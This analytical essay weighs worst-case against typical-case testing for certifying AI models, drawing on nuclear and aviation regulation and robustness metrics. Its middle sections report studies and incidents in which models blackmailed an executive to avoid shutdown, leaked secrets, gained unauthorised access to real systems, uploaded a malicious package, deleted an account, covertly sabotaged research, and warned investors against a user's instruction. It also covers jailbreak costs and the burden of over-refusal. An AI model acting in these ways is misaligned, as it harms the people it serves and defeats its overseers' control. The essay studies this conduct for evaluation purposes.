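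Adversarial risk analysis tries to account for a strategic attacker without assuming the worst. As *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains, critics of ordinary game theory object that its solutions are conservative and that it assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's options and goals. Conventional risk analysis doesn't need that assumption, but it cannot represent an opponent who thinks ahead. Adversarial risk analysis finds the best choice for the defender alone, based on the defender's uncertain beliefs about what the attacker wants and can do. For a game with four players, it requires three probability distributions, while a full game-theoretic treatment with uncertain opponents requires twelve.

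*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022), on long-running attacks against computer networks, suggests a worst-case assessment when analysts lack even those beliefs and cannot make a reasonable guess at the distributions. The argument for planning this way also depends on how much it sacrifices. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes a study of transport networks whose operators do not know where an attack will come. The study favours a minimax plan that spreads traffic over several routes, as long as the burden of extra travel is small compared with the losses an attack could cause. For the pharmacy, choosing B means 4,000 more failures per million ordinary requests.

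### A hundred failures a day

Scale is a reason to test under worst-case conditions even if nobody attacks the system. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and fails seriously in one out of a million, it will fail about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. A laboratory that tested 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing no such failure.

As it stands, this is an argument for a stricter limit on the failure rate rather than for worst-case testing. If one serious failure a day is tolerable, the limit should be one in 100 million. Scale even makes the average more informative in one respect. If failures are independent, the daily total will nearly always be between 80 and 120, and an insurer could price harm that predictable.

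The difficulty of verifying the stricter limit strengthens the argument. By the 3/n rule, the laboratory would need 300 million conversations without a failure, and judging them at two minutes each would take ten million hours. A deliberate search is therefore the practical way to find failures, even for a certifier who cares only about their rate. But a search does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, so it cannot show that the system meets the limit.

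The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because every customer uses a copy of the same model and attackers share wording that works. Goodfellow argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by other models, and that the proportion of inputs that cause errors matters little. His example is an early attack on image classifiers that alters an image in a single calculated step. The resulting images are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that random sampling would essentially never find one, yet most undefended classifiers misclassify them. A failure rate of one in a million on random conversations therefore means 100 failures a day only if nobody is looking for them.

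### Harms that an average hides

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If 999,999 out of every million failures cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion, the average cost is about $1,100. A laboratory that examines 10,000 failures has a 99% chance of seeing only the small ones and reporting an average of $100. Otherwise it will probably see one large failure and report about $100,100, which is also far from the true average.

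Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x times the smallest possible loss is 1/x^α. At α = 1.1, the largest 0.01% of losses contribute 43% of the average. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the sample mean tends to keep growing as testers collect more cases.

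Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers who make claims about AI safety face losses of this kind. Navaie proposes a code of practice that aims to make such claims easier to check, but does not certify systems. Where the distribution has a long tail, Navaie writes, mean performance does not summarise what matters, which is the tail. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI research, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

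Testing is also harder when the harm is irreversible. A pharmacy that discovers wrong answers about opening hours can correct them and test again, but nobody can repeat the test after an attacker has released a pathogen. Navaie notes that researchers cannot ethically let a system fail this way to study it, so the evidence will contain few or no examples of the failures that matter most.

The calculation already accounts for severe harm through H, as someone who prefers averages could point out, but for the worst harms H is little more than a guess. If H could be anything from 1,000 to a million, the break-even share of attacks lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million. If H is a million, a single attack a day on an assistant with 100 million daily conversations is enough to favour B. The certifier then doesn't need to settle the value of q, because nearly any plausible value leads to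 the same choice.

However, a heavy tail does not by itself determine what the laboratory should test. It supports distrust of sample means more clearly than it supports any particular replacement. A distribution without an upper limit has no maximum to measure. The laboratory could also estimate the shape of the tail, as Jones and colleagues tried to do for dangerous answers, which requires neither a plain average nor a worst case.

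### What nuclear regulators do

Navaie cites the example of nuclear power, where regulators, Navaie writes, "do not judge safety by expected outcomes" but require several layers of protection (defence in depth), spare equipment, and explicit analysis of uncertainty. One of the documents cited for this, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a more mixed picture.

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how the owner of a reactor can justify a change to its design or operation. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the ways an accident could start and unfold, then estimate how often each would happen. The guide compares the results with numerical limits on the frequency of damage to the reactor core:

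| Increase in core damage per reactor per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, usually without requiring a calculated total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. These are limits on expected frequencies, and the guide adds the average risks from fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards. It also repeats a 1995 policy of using such assessments to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in the rules.

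Navaie's description is therefore partly true but too strong. The same guide requires defence in depth and safety margins as well as acceptable numbers, and it calls the limits approximate. The NRC says it chose a more restrictive policy than it otherwise might have, because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

More recent rules rely more on probability. The NRC affirmed a voluntary alternative route to a reactor licence on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC's *Part 53* gives probabilistic risk assessment a prominent role on this route and drops the single failure criterion. Under that criterion, designers must allow for the loss of a component without explicitly considering how much it contributes to overall risk.

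A better lesson for AI may be that regulators can rely on probabilities as far as their data allow. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of equipment failures and long experience of how accidents begin. Navaie acknowledges that AI safety lacks comparable data on failure rates, a well-defined list of ways to fail, and systems that stay the same over time. This supports wide safety margins now and a gradual move towards measured rates as evidence accumulates. Even a complete set of failure records would not solve the problem of attackers, who, unlike floods and earthquakes, can study a system's defences.

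### Models without a single use

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors could describe which metal parts a scratch detector would inspect, but nobody can do the same for a model that people use to write software, plan lessons and ask about medicines. If a developer has logs, the laboratory can sample what people do with the model, but the result is an average over a mix of uses that may not match any particular buyer's.

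Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of programming tasks and 2% of medical questions. As with the red and blue metal parts, its overall failure rate depends on the mixture. A certificate that gave the higher rate, 2%, as an upper limit would hold for every mixture, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. This seems to be the strongest argument for worst-case reporting when there are no attackers, as it protects buyers whose pattern of use the laboratory cannot predict.

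This is a limited kind of worst case, though, because the 2% is itself an average over medical questions and the guarantee covers only the uses the laboratory has tested. If next year's customers ask the model to negotiate contracts, neither figure applies. Navaie argues that the possible inputs and outputs of a capable general-purpose system are effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance. That is as much a problem for worst-case testing as for typical-case testing, because without an adequate list of uses a laboratory can neither sample them well nor find the worst one.

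### Wald's rule and Harsanyi's objection

An old dispute about how to choose when the probabilities are unknown lies behind the four premises. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for such choices. One of them, *maximin*, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald and is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. When outcomes are losses, this means minimising the maximum loss.

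The rules can lead to different conclusions about the pharmacy if the certifier knows only that attacks will make up either none or 1.5% of the requests. The table gives failures per million requests.

| | No attacks | 1.5% attacks | Average of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 | 9,985 | 5,493 | 2,060 |
| System B | 5,000 | 7,925 | 6,463 | 4,000 |

Wald's rule selects B because its worst result is 7,925 failures, compared with 9,985 for A. Laplace's rule treats the two possibilities as equally likely and selects A. Savage's rule, which minimises the largest regret (the number of failures that the other system would have avoided), also selects A. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each system's best and worst results, and selects B only if the certifier gives the worst result more than about 66% of the weight.

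A serious problem with Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how the certifier divides up the possibilities. If the certifier splits "1.5% attacks" into attacks by amateurs and attacks by criminals, each of the three cases gets a third of the weight. A's average rises to 6,990 and B's to 6,950, so the rule now selects B although nothing about the systems has changed. Hubin (1980) points out that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely without restriction leads to contradictions, and that nobody had found an acceptable restriction. But he adds that this does not establish maximin, since there are other ways to choose under ignorance.

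The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would use maximin to choose its institutions. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York, however unlikely the crash and however much better the job, and nobody should ever cross a street.

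Harsanyi's general objection to maximin is that it is irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely event, however small its probability. If certifiers applied maximin without limiting the set of cases, they would refuse every capable model. Maximin also ignores everything except the worst result, so a system that failed on 20% of all requests, ordinary or not, would tie with B.

The verdict also depends on the most extreme case the certifier considers. In the pharmacy example, Wald's rule selects B because the certifier allowed for attack shares of up to 1.5%. With an upper limit of 0.5%, it would select A. The natural reason for setting a limit is that higher shares are unlikely, but the result then depends on a judgment about probability, which the rule was meant to avoid.

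The best reply accepts much of this. Harsanyi allows that maximin gives reasonable decisions, but only when it does about as well as maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A contest with capable attackers is such a situation. Attackers become more likely to use method 2 when the pharmacy installs filter X, whereas the New Yorker's plane is no more likely to crash because he has accepted the Chicago job. If attackers are nearly certain to find the worst case and use it, a certifier who plans for it is also taking the probabilities into account.

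The same reply can also address the boundary. The certifier uses judgements of likelihood to draw up the threat model, then judges the system by the worst that the attackers in it could do. Others may still dispute the boundary, but they can at least do so before the test. The reply does not work for a wrong dose given to an ordinary customer. Nobody is searching for that mistake, so its probability stays roughly what the laboratory measured, and the certifier should weigh it by how often it happens and how much harm it does.

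## The argument for typical conditions: prediction, comparison and cost

Defenders of typical-case testing start from ordinary mistakes, which occur without anyone searching for them. They want a certificate to predict what will happen to users and bystanders, help buyers choose between products, and rest on results that a second laboratory can reproduce. They add that the burden of strict tests falls mostly on people who never attack anything.

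### A blackmail test and what it predicts

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested whether AI models would act against the companies deploying them. According to The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown*, the researchers used 16 leading models from several developers as email agents in simulated companies. The models could read sensitive messages and send their own without human oversight.

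In the best-known scenario, the model learns from a fictional firm's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to take it offline and seems to be having an affair. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the researchers had told Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In a text-only version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Many models did so even when their goals did not conflict with the company's and it was only replacing them with a better-performing model. In another scenario, every model leaked secret plans to a competitor at least some of the time. A third, which Fortune (2025) calls deliberately extreme, gave the models a chance to kill the executive by cancelling an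 emergency alert.

The 96% is a rate within one scenario. To predict what users will experience, a certifier also needs to know how often such situations arise:

share of uses with blackmail = share of uses like the scenario × blackmail rate in the scenario

The study measured only the last factor. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day and one in ten million resembles the scenario, a 96% blackmail rate would produce about ten attempts a day. If one in 100 billion does, the same rate would produce about one attempt every three years.

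*Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports that the company said its results did not reflect a typical or likely occurrence in how people use these models today. In a real company, a model would have many other options before blackmail, such as making an ethical argument. The blackmail rates also changed when the researchers altered details of the experiment.

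### Missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

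Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers can prompt AI models in a similar way. According to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the study provides little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in the real world, since nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived situation.

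They also want control conditions. In one experiment, a model had to solve a series of maths problems but was told to shut down halfway through, and it sometimes overrode that instruction. A control could create the same conflict in a harmless setting, for example by telling the model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If the model was just as inconsistent about dessert, the shutdown result would mainly show that models handle contradictory instructions badly.

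Summerfield and colleagues argue that one frightening case is not enough, though a defender of worst-case testing might say it is. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out, they point out, may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can settle which. This is a good objection to anecdotes but a weaker one to the blackmail study, where the behaviour recurred in most runs and across developers. It is still unclear how far that study's result extends beyond its scenario.

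*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters before its safety training. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when they gave the AI in the story another name. This fits Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with actors, whose conduct on stage does not predict how they behave elsewhere.

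But training that did not resemble the test also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the blackmail test and two similar tests as much as their best training on lookalike scenarios did, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also improved the model's results on a broader assessment. These results would be hard to explain if the test scenarios measured only how a model responds to one kind of story.

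Training on scenarios that resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not in assessments that the researchers had held back. The first attempt, with about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, reduced the average rate on the three tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A certifier who relied on the blackmail test alone would have missed this. The same could happen with a typical-case test that reused its questions, which is why Nessler and colleagues insist on fresh ones.

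### Unauthorised actions on real systems

Events in 2026 weakened the objection that harmful behaviour appears only in contrived scenarios. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth, which had happened in January.

Anthropic describes all four as security exercises that went wrong. The model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the run Anthropic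 studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

These incidents show that models can do unauthorised harm even when nobody has designed the situation to provoke it. They do not confirm the blackmail study's more specific finding about models that protect themselves. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve very long-term goals.

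*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to blackmail from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This shows that coercion by an AI agent can happen in ordinary use, but a single case can't show how often.

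Anthropic's incidents come with more numbers, though they give wildly different rates depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| All runs in the widest search, about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Security tests that Anthropic first thought might have had internet access, about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 23,500 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of the exercise | about 30% |
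| Claude Mythos 5 in the same simulation | about 80% |

The first row divides the seven runs in the four incidents by the number of transcripts, and the second does the same for the six runs in the first three incidents. The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 55 million. The searches covered mainly tests and training, so none of these figures is a rate for customers. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. That is plausible, but it comes from the company that sells the models. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

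Random sampling would have been unlikely to find the problem. At a rate of 1 in 69 million, a laboratory would need a sample of about 206 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including even one such run. The scenarios that testers designed before release did not reveal the problem either. Anthropic says this was because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

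The most useful evidence for prediction may come from Anthropic's later experiments, which replayed parts of the incidents with one detail changed at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 went on to engage the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. When evidence that the company was real was added, the rate was still 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. A buyer who knows how often its agents will work without clear limits can predict their behaviour better from these figures than from a single rate in one dramatic scenario.

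### When every system fails

A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. If the blackmail scenario had been a pass-or-fail requirement in June 2025, the five models with reported rates of 79% to 96% would all have failed, and the results would not have helped a buyer choose among them. The test now has the opposite problem for recent Claude models, because Anthropic says that every one since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

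Information theory puts a number on the loss. If a share p of systems pass, a verdict carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

of information. This is 1 bit when half the systems pass, but only about 0.08 bits when 1% do.

However, ranking products is not the main purpose of a certificate. If every assistant on the market will give an anonymous customer a recipe for poison after two messages, the pharmacy needs to know that, and perhaps none of them should be certified. The objection is stronger when the required protection exceeds what the buyer needs. A shop that uses an assistant to answer questions about parking gains little from learning that a team of experts could get past its safeguards in a month.

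For buyers in between, a laboratory can grade systems by how much effort an attack takes. FAR.AI's figures for the cost of a first universal jailbreak are one example. They distinguish between models that may all be breakable, and a buyer can compare each figure with what a successful attack would be worth to an attacker. If it were worth $100, someone might attack Grok, at $58, but not Gemini, at $278.

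Grading by effort is fair only if the testers search equally hard for each system's weaknesses. The Decoder notes that the researchers had tailored the 2025 scenarios to Anthropic's models. Lynch and colleagues give a similar warning about their own follow-up. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent objects to an experiment, and its colleagues run the experiment anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and ten other models never did. But the researchers had developed the scenario by testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may mean only that they had not found the version that would lead it to act covertly.

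The small number of runs also makes it hard to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered openly in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 8. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 11% to 47% for the first and 22% to 61% for the second. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can establish that a behaviour recurs but not which model is worse. More runs would narrow these intervals but would not correct the bias in how the researchers chose the scenario.

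### Repeating the test

A second laboratory can check a typical-case result by drawing new cases under the same rule. Suppose two laboratories each test system A, the first pharmacy assistant, on 10,000 ordinary requests. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so each laboratory should count about ten failures, and nearly always between 4 and 17. If one reports 10 and the other 60, somebody has probably made a mistake.

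The worst result a laboratory finds depends much more on how hard it searches. Suppose one wording in a thousand reliably makes the assistant give a recipe for poison. A laboratory that tries 100 random wordings has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, while a laboratory that tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. The first may report finding no successful attack and the second may report that the assistant is easy to break, and both reports would be honest.

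Fixing the budget and publishing it makes the results comparable, but the laboratories can still disagree. If both try 700 wordings, each has about a 50% chance of success, so they will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. A better procedure would repeat the whole search several times and report how often it succeeds. Another laboratory could then check a result such as "three of ten searches with this budget broke the system", allowing for chance variation.

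An attacker's skill is harder to standardize than the number of attempts, as FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks showed. Laboratories could share the same attack software, but developers would then train against it, and the test would lose its value, as the blackmail scenario did.

Any laboratory with access to the same version of a system can repeat a successful attack by replaying the wording that worked, which may take minutes. The repeatability problem therefore mainly affects results where no attack succeeded, which are the ones that lead to certificates. Gilmer and colleagues report that later work found 18 proposed defences for machine-learning systems to be weaker than their inventors had claimed. They recommend looking for "hardness inversion", where a system appears to resist a powerful attacker better than a weak one, because it is a sign that the search for attacks was incomplete.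 Nova Lite showed this pattern in Cisco's tests.

Typical-case tests also become harder to repeat as systems gain tools and work with other systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system and then to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. Two laboratories can sample the same kind of customer question fairly easily, but reproducing a company's files, software and staff is much harder.

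Publishing the budget is also far from standard practice. NPR reports that developers often give few details of how they reached their evaluation results, and that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

### What strictness costs

An assistant that refuses every request will pass any test that counts only dangerous answers. Real safeguards refuse less often, but they still turn away some people with legitimate questions. In an invented example, the pharmacy gets a million ordinary requests and 1,000 attacks, and can choose between two filters. The first blocks 95% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests, and the second blocks 99% of attacks and 5% of ordinary requests.

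A test under attack favours the second filter, which stops 40 more attacks. It also turns away 40,000 more customers, or 1,000 for each additional attack it stops. This could be worthwhile if the attackers want nerve agents, but not if they want rude jokes. Some of those customers will guess their dose instead, so refusals can cause the same kind of harm that the filter is meant to prevent. A certificate that reports only blocked attacks omits these refusals, which the laboratory can measure only by sampling ordinary requests.

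An agent can do more than help or refuse. Lynch and colleagues simulated a company founder who hides a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him, even removing the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it passed information from his laptop to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. In a third, it refused to send a misleading notice. A developer who trained the model only against helping with fraud might get more runs like the second. A test that counts only complicity would record this as an improvement, though a customer whose honest but confusing accounts triggered a similar warning would not consider it one.

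The older evidence on lost accuracy comes from image classifiers. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences against attack increased the error rate on ordinary images. They pointed out that these defences made it easier to attack a classifier simply by submitting ordinary, unaltered images until it got one wrong. They concluded that certifiers should assume a loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure.

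This assumption is too general. Someone who wants any wrong answer from the pharmacy's assistants would need to ask system A about 1,000 ordinary questions and system B about 200. But a deliberate attack takes fewer than two attempts on average against A and five against B, so B is still more secure. The argument applies mainly to attackers who lack the skill or access to do more than ask ordinary questions. A certifier also can't use losses measured on image classifiers in 2018 to estimate the losses that safeguards cause in a chat assistant today.

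Testing also takes time, and AEF-1 often calls for 20 business days, or four weeks. If the pharmacy's assistant would prevent a net five dosing errors a day, a four-week delay would result in 140 more errors. That loss is real but limited, and the pharmacy can reduce it by starting with a small group of customers while the tests continue.

### Justifying the threat model

The costs are hardest to justify when they go towards protection against attackers who do not exist. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to an image. Many of the papers suggested that the changes had to be too subtle for people to notice. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would face that restriction and found none. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind, and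 spammers design their images from scratch.

The restriction matters because a defence against subtle changes may fail against obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they altered the background and left the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. When they drew random lines across the images, they typically needed only six attempts to find an error.

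They therefore ask researchers to base each threat model on at least one real system, and to explain why any loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable. They praise a spam filter that other researchers had built to catch deliberate misspellings, because spammers were using that trick at the time. The filter would still have failed in the worst case. Certifiers could adopt the same rule, but they would need an exception for threats that are new or too dangerous to wait for, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

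Goodfellow wants researchers to approximate the conditions of actual use, rather than assume that attackers are never present or always present. His position suggests how typical conditions can include attackers. If a pharmacy expects one request in 200 to be an attack, a representative sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 50 attacks. That is too few to measure well how often attacks succeed, so the laboratory would test more attacks and correct for the oversampling, as it did with questions about small children. It would also have to revise the one-in-200 estimate after the assistant goes on sale, because attackers will learn how well it resists them.

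## Conditions between the average and the maximum

Even when a random sample contains the expected share of attacks, its average can hide a high failure rate in a few hard cases among many easy ones. The maximum has the opposite problem, because one extreme condition decides the result. Certifiers who want something in between can give more weight to the sample's worst results, or test against a credible worst case, which is the worst condition within a limit that a rule or threat model sets in advance.

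### Quantiles and tail averages

Suppose a laboratory divides a system's operating conditions into ten equally likely classes. The system fails on 0.1% of requests in eight of the classes, 2% in the ninth and 40% in the tenth. The table summarises these invented figures in four ways.

| Summary of the ten failure rates | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% |
| Mean | 4.28% |
| Average of the worst fifth | 21% |
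| Maximum | 40% |

If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 5%, the system passes on the median or the mean and fails on the other two.

The median is the 50% quantile. The quantile at level p is the lowest failure rate that the system stays at or below in at least a share p of the conditions. In the example, the 80% quantile is also 0.1%, the 90% quantile is 2% and the 95% quantile is 40%. A quantile does not depend on how bad the results above it are. If the system failed on every request in the tenth class, its 90% quantile would still be 2%.

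A tail average does take those results into account. It is the mean over a chosen share of the worst conditions, and people who manage financial risk call it conditional value at risk. The worst fifth of the conditions consists of the ninth and tenth classes, so the tail average is (2% + 40%)/2 = 21%. It would rise to 51% if the tenth class always failed. The general formula is

tail average = quantile + (average excess over the quantile) ÷ (share of conditions in the tail)

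For the worst fifth, the 80% quantile is 0.1%. The ninth class exceeds it by 1.9 percentage points and the tenth by 39.9, so the average excess over all ten classes is 4.18 points, and the measure is 0.1 + 4.18/0.2 = 21%. The certifier can make the measure stricter by choosing a smaller share. The worst 100% gives the mean, the worst half gives 8.5%, and the worst tenth gives the maximum.

The tail average also gives an upper limit on the mean failure rate if the laboratory has misjudged how people will use the system. The average of the worst fifth is the highest mean the system can reach as long as no class becomes more than five times as common as the laboratory assumed. If attackers hear about the tenth class and its share of requests rises from 10% to 50%, the mean increases to about 20%, still below the worst-fifth average of 21%. If all requests fall in the tenth class, the mean is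 40% and the limit no longer holds. A certifier can therefore choose what share to average based on how far actual use might drift from the forecast.

These measures also differ in how much they depend on the laboratory's choice of cases. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that removing the worst case from a test set is likely to change a worst-case score, and that even a mean depends on how testers draw the examples. Without the tenth class, the maximum in the example falls from 40% to 2% and the mean from 4.28% to 0.31%. If testers instead split the tenth class into two equal halves, one that fails 80% of the time and one that never fails, the maximum doubles to 80%, while the mean stays the same and the average of the worst fifth hardly moves. A certifier who reports a maximum over classes should expect it to rise whenever testers split the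 classes.

Random sampling can put an upper limit on a quantile but not on the maximum. If the laboratory draws 300 conditions at random and measures the failure rate in each, the 3/n rule implies with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of all conditions are worse than the worst of the 300. The system could still fail every time in that 1%, but this would add at most five percentage points to the average failure rate in the worst fifth of conditions, since a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. Harm measured in money or lives has no upper limit, so a rare condition the laboratory missed could raise the tail average by any amount.

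### Robustness to most alterations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, apply a quantile to altered inputs. Under their definition, a classifier counts as robust even if it mislabels a photograph after a chosen fraction ρ of the alterations within a set distance. More generally, if the tester draws an alteration x′ at random, the score is the smallest t for which

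probability that the loss at x′ exceeds t ≤ ρ

This is the quantile at level 1 − ρ. Setting ρ to zero gives the worst case, excluding isolated alterations that random sampling would never produce.

Probabilistic robustness is meant to avoid the drawbacks of protecting against every possible alteration. Developers often make classifiers robust through adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most harmful alteration of each training image and trains on the result. Robey and colleagues consider this overly conservative, because it can lower accuracy on unaltered images to protect against a tiny share of alterations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the theoretical case for their approach. In the high-dimensional settings it analyses, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as the best possible classifier, whereas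 similar results for adversarial training show a loss of accuracy. Training for probabilistic robustness also needs no more examples than ordinary training, while adversarial training can need arbitrarily many.

Training a network directly on a quantile is hard because the quantile depends on how many alterations cross a limit, and a small change to the network usually leaves that number the same. The researchers' algorithm therefore lowers the tail average, which is never below the quantile at the same level. On three standard collections of small images, they report a good balance between average and worst-case performance, with much less computation than adversarial training.

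*Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) moves between the two extremes more gradually, by raising each loss to a power q, averaging the results, and taking the qth root. For the ten classes above, q = 1 gives the mean of 4.28%, q = 2 gives 12.7%, and q = 10 gives 31.8%. As q increases further, the result approaches the maximum of 40%. Every class counts toward the result, which is an advantage over a quantile. But few buyers would understand a certificate with q = 10, while "the worst fifth of conditions" needs little explanation.

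An attacker can defeat probabilistic robustness by using the fraction of alterations it excludes. If 1% of alterations fool a classifier, an attacker who tries a few hundred at random will probably find one, and an attacker who can calculate which changes raise the loss may need only one attempt. In Goodfellow's example of a single-step attack, the images that fooled the classifier were very rare but easy to construct. Such a classifier could be robust to 99.9999% of random alterations and still offer almost no protection against an attacker. Unlike randomised smoothing, a test for probabilistic robustness does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand every alteration within a radius.

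The excluded fraction can also be unfair, because the failures may all fall on the same people. If a certificate allows failures on 1% of phrasings, and that 1% consists of questions in one regional dialect, the pharmacy's customers who speak it will get wrong answers every time, while other customers will get none. Probabilistic robustness works best for disturbances that nobody chooses and that affect everyone in turn, such as vibration in a camera above a production line.

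### Engine failures and broken pipes

A second way to stop short of the maximum is to list the bad events that a design must withstand, as aviation authorities do for take-off. Part 25 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, which covers large airliners, requires the manufacturer to assume that an engine fails during the take-off run, and that it is the engine whose loss affects the aircraft most. The pilot must be able to stop on the runway if the engine fails below a calculated decision speed, and to continue and climb on the remaining engines if it fails above that speed. Once the landing gear is up, the aircraft must gain at least 24 metres of height for every kilometre it travels if it has two engines, 27 metres if it has three, and 30 if it has four.

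Two competent test crews would derive nearly the same test from these rules, because the regulator has specified the failure, when it happens and the performance required to pass. The crews don't need to know how often engines fail, or to search for anything worse, such as the loss of both engines.

US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines in January 2009, when it hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York. The pilots landed on the Hudson River and all 155 people on board survived. For events beyond the take-off limit, aviation relies on other measures, including emergency training, bird-strike tests on engines, and equipment for leaving the aircraft on water. These measures can also have gaps. Accident investigators found that the checklist for losing both engines was written for use at high altitude, so the crew had no time to complete it.

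Nuclear regulators use the term *design-basis accident* for an accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. One example is a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the plant's owner to show by calculation that the emergency cooling would keep the metal casing of the fuel below 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C. Regulators use the term "beyond design basis" for accidents they judge too unlikely for the design to cover in full.

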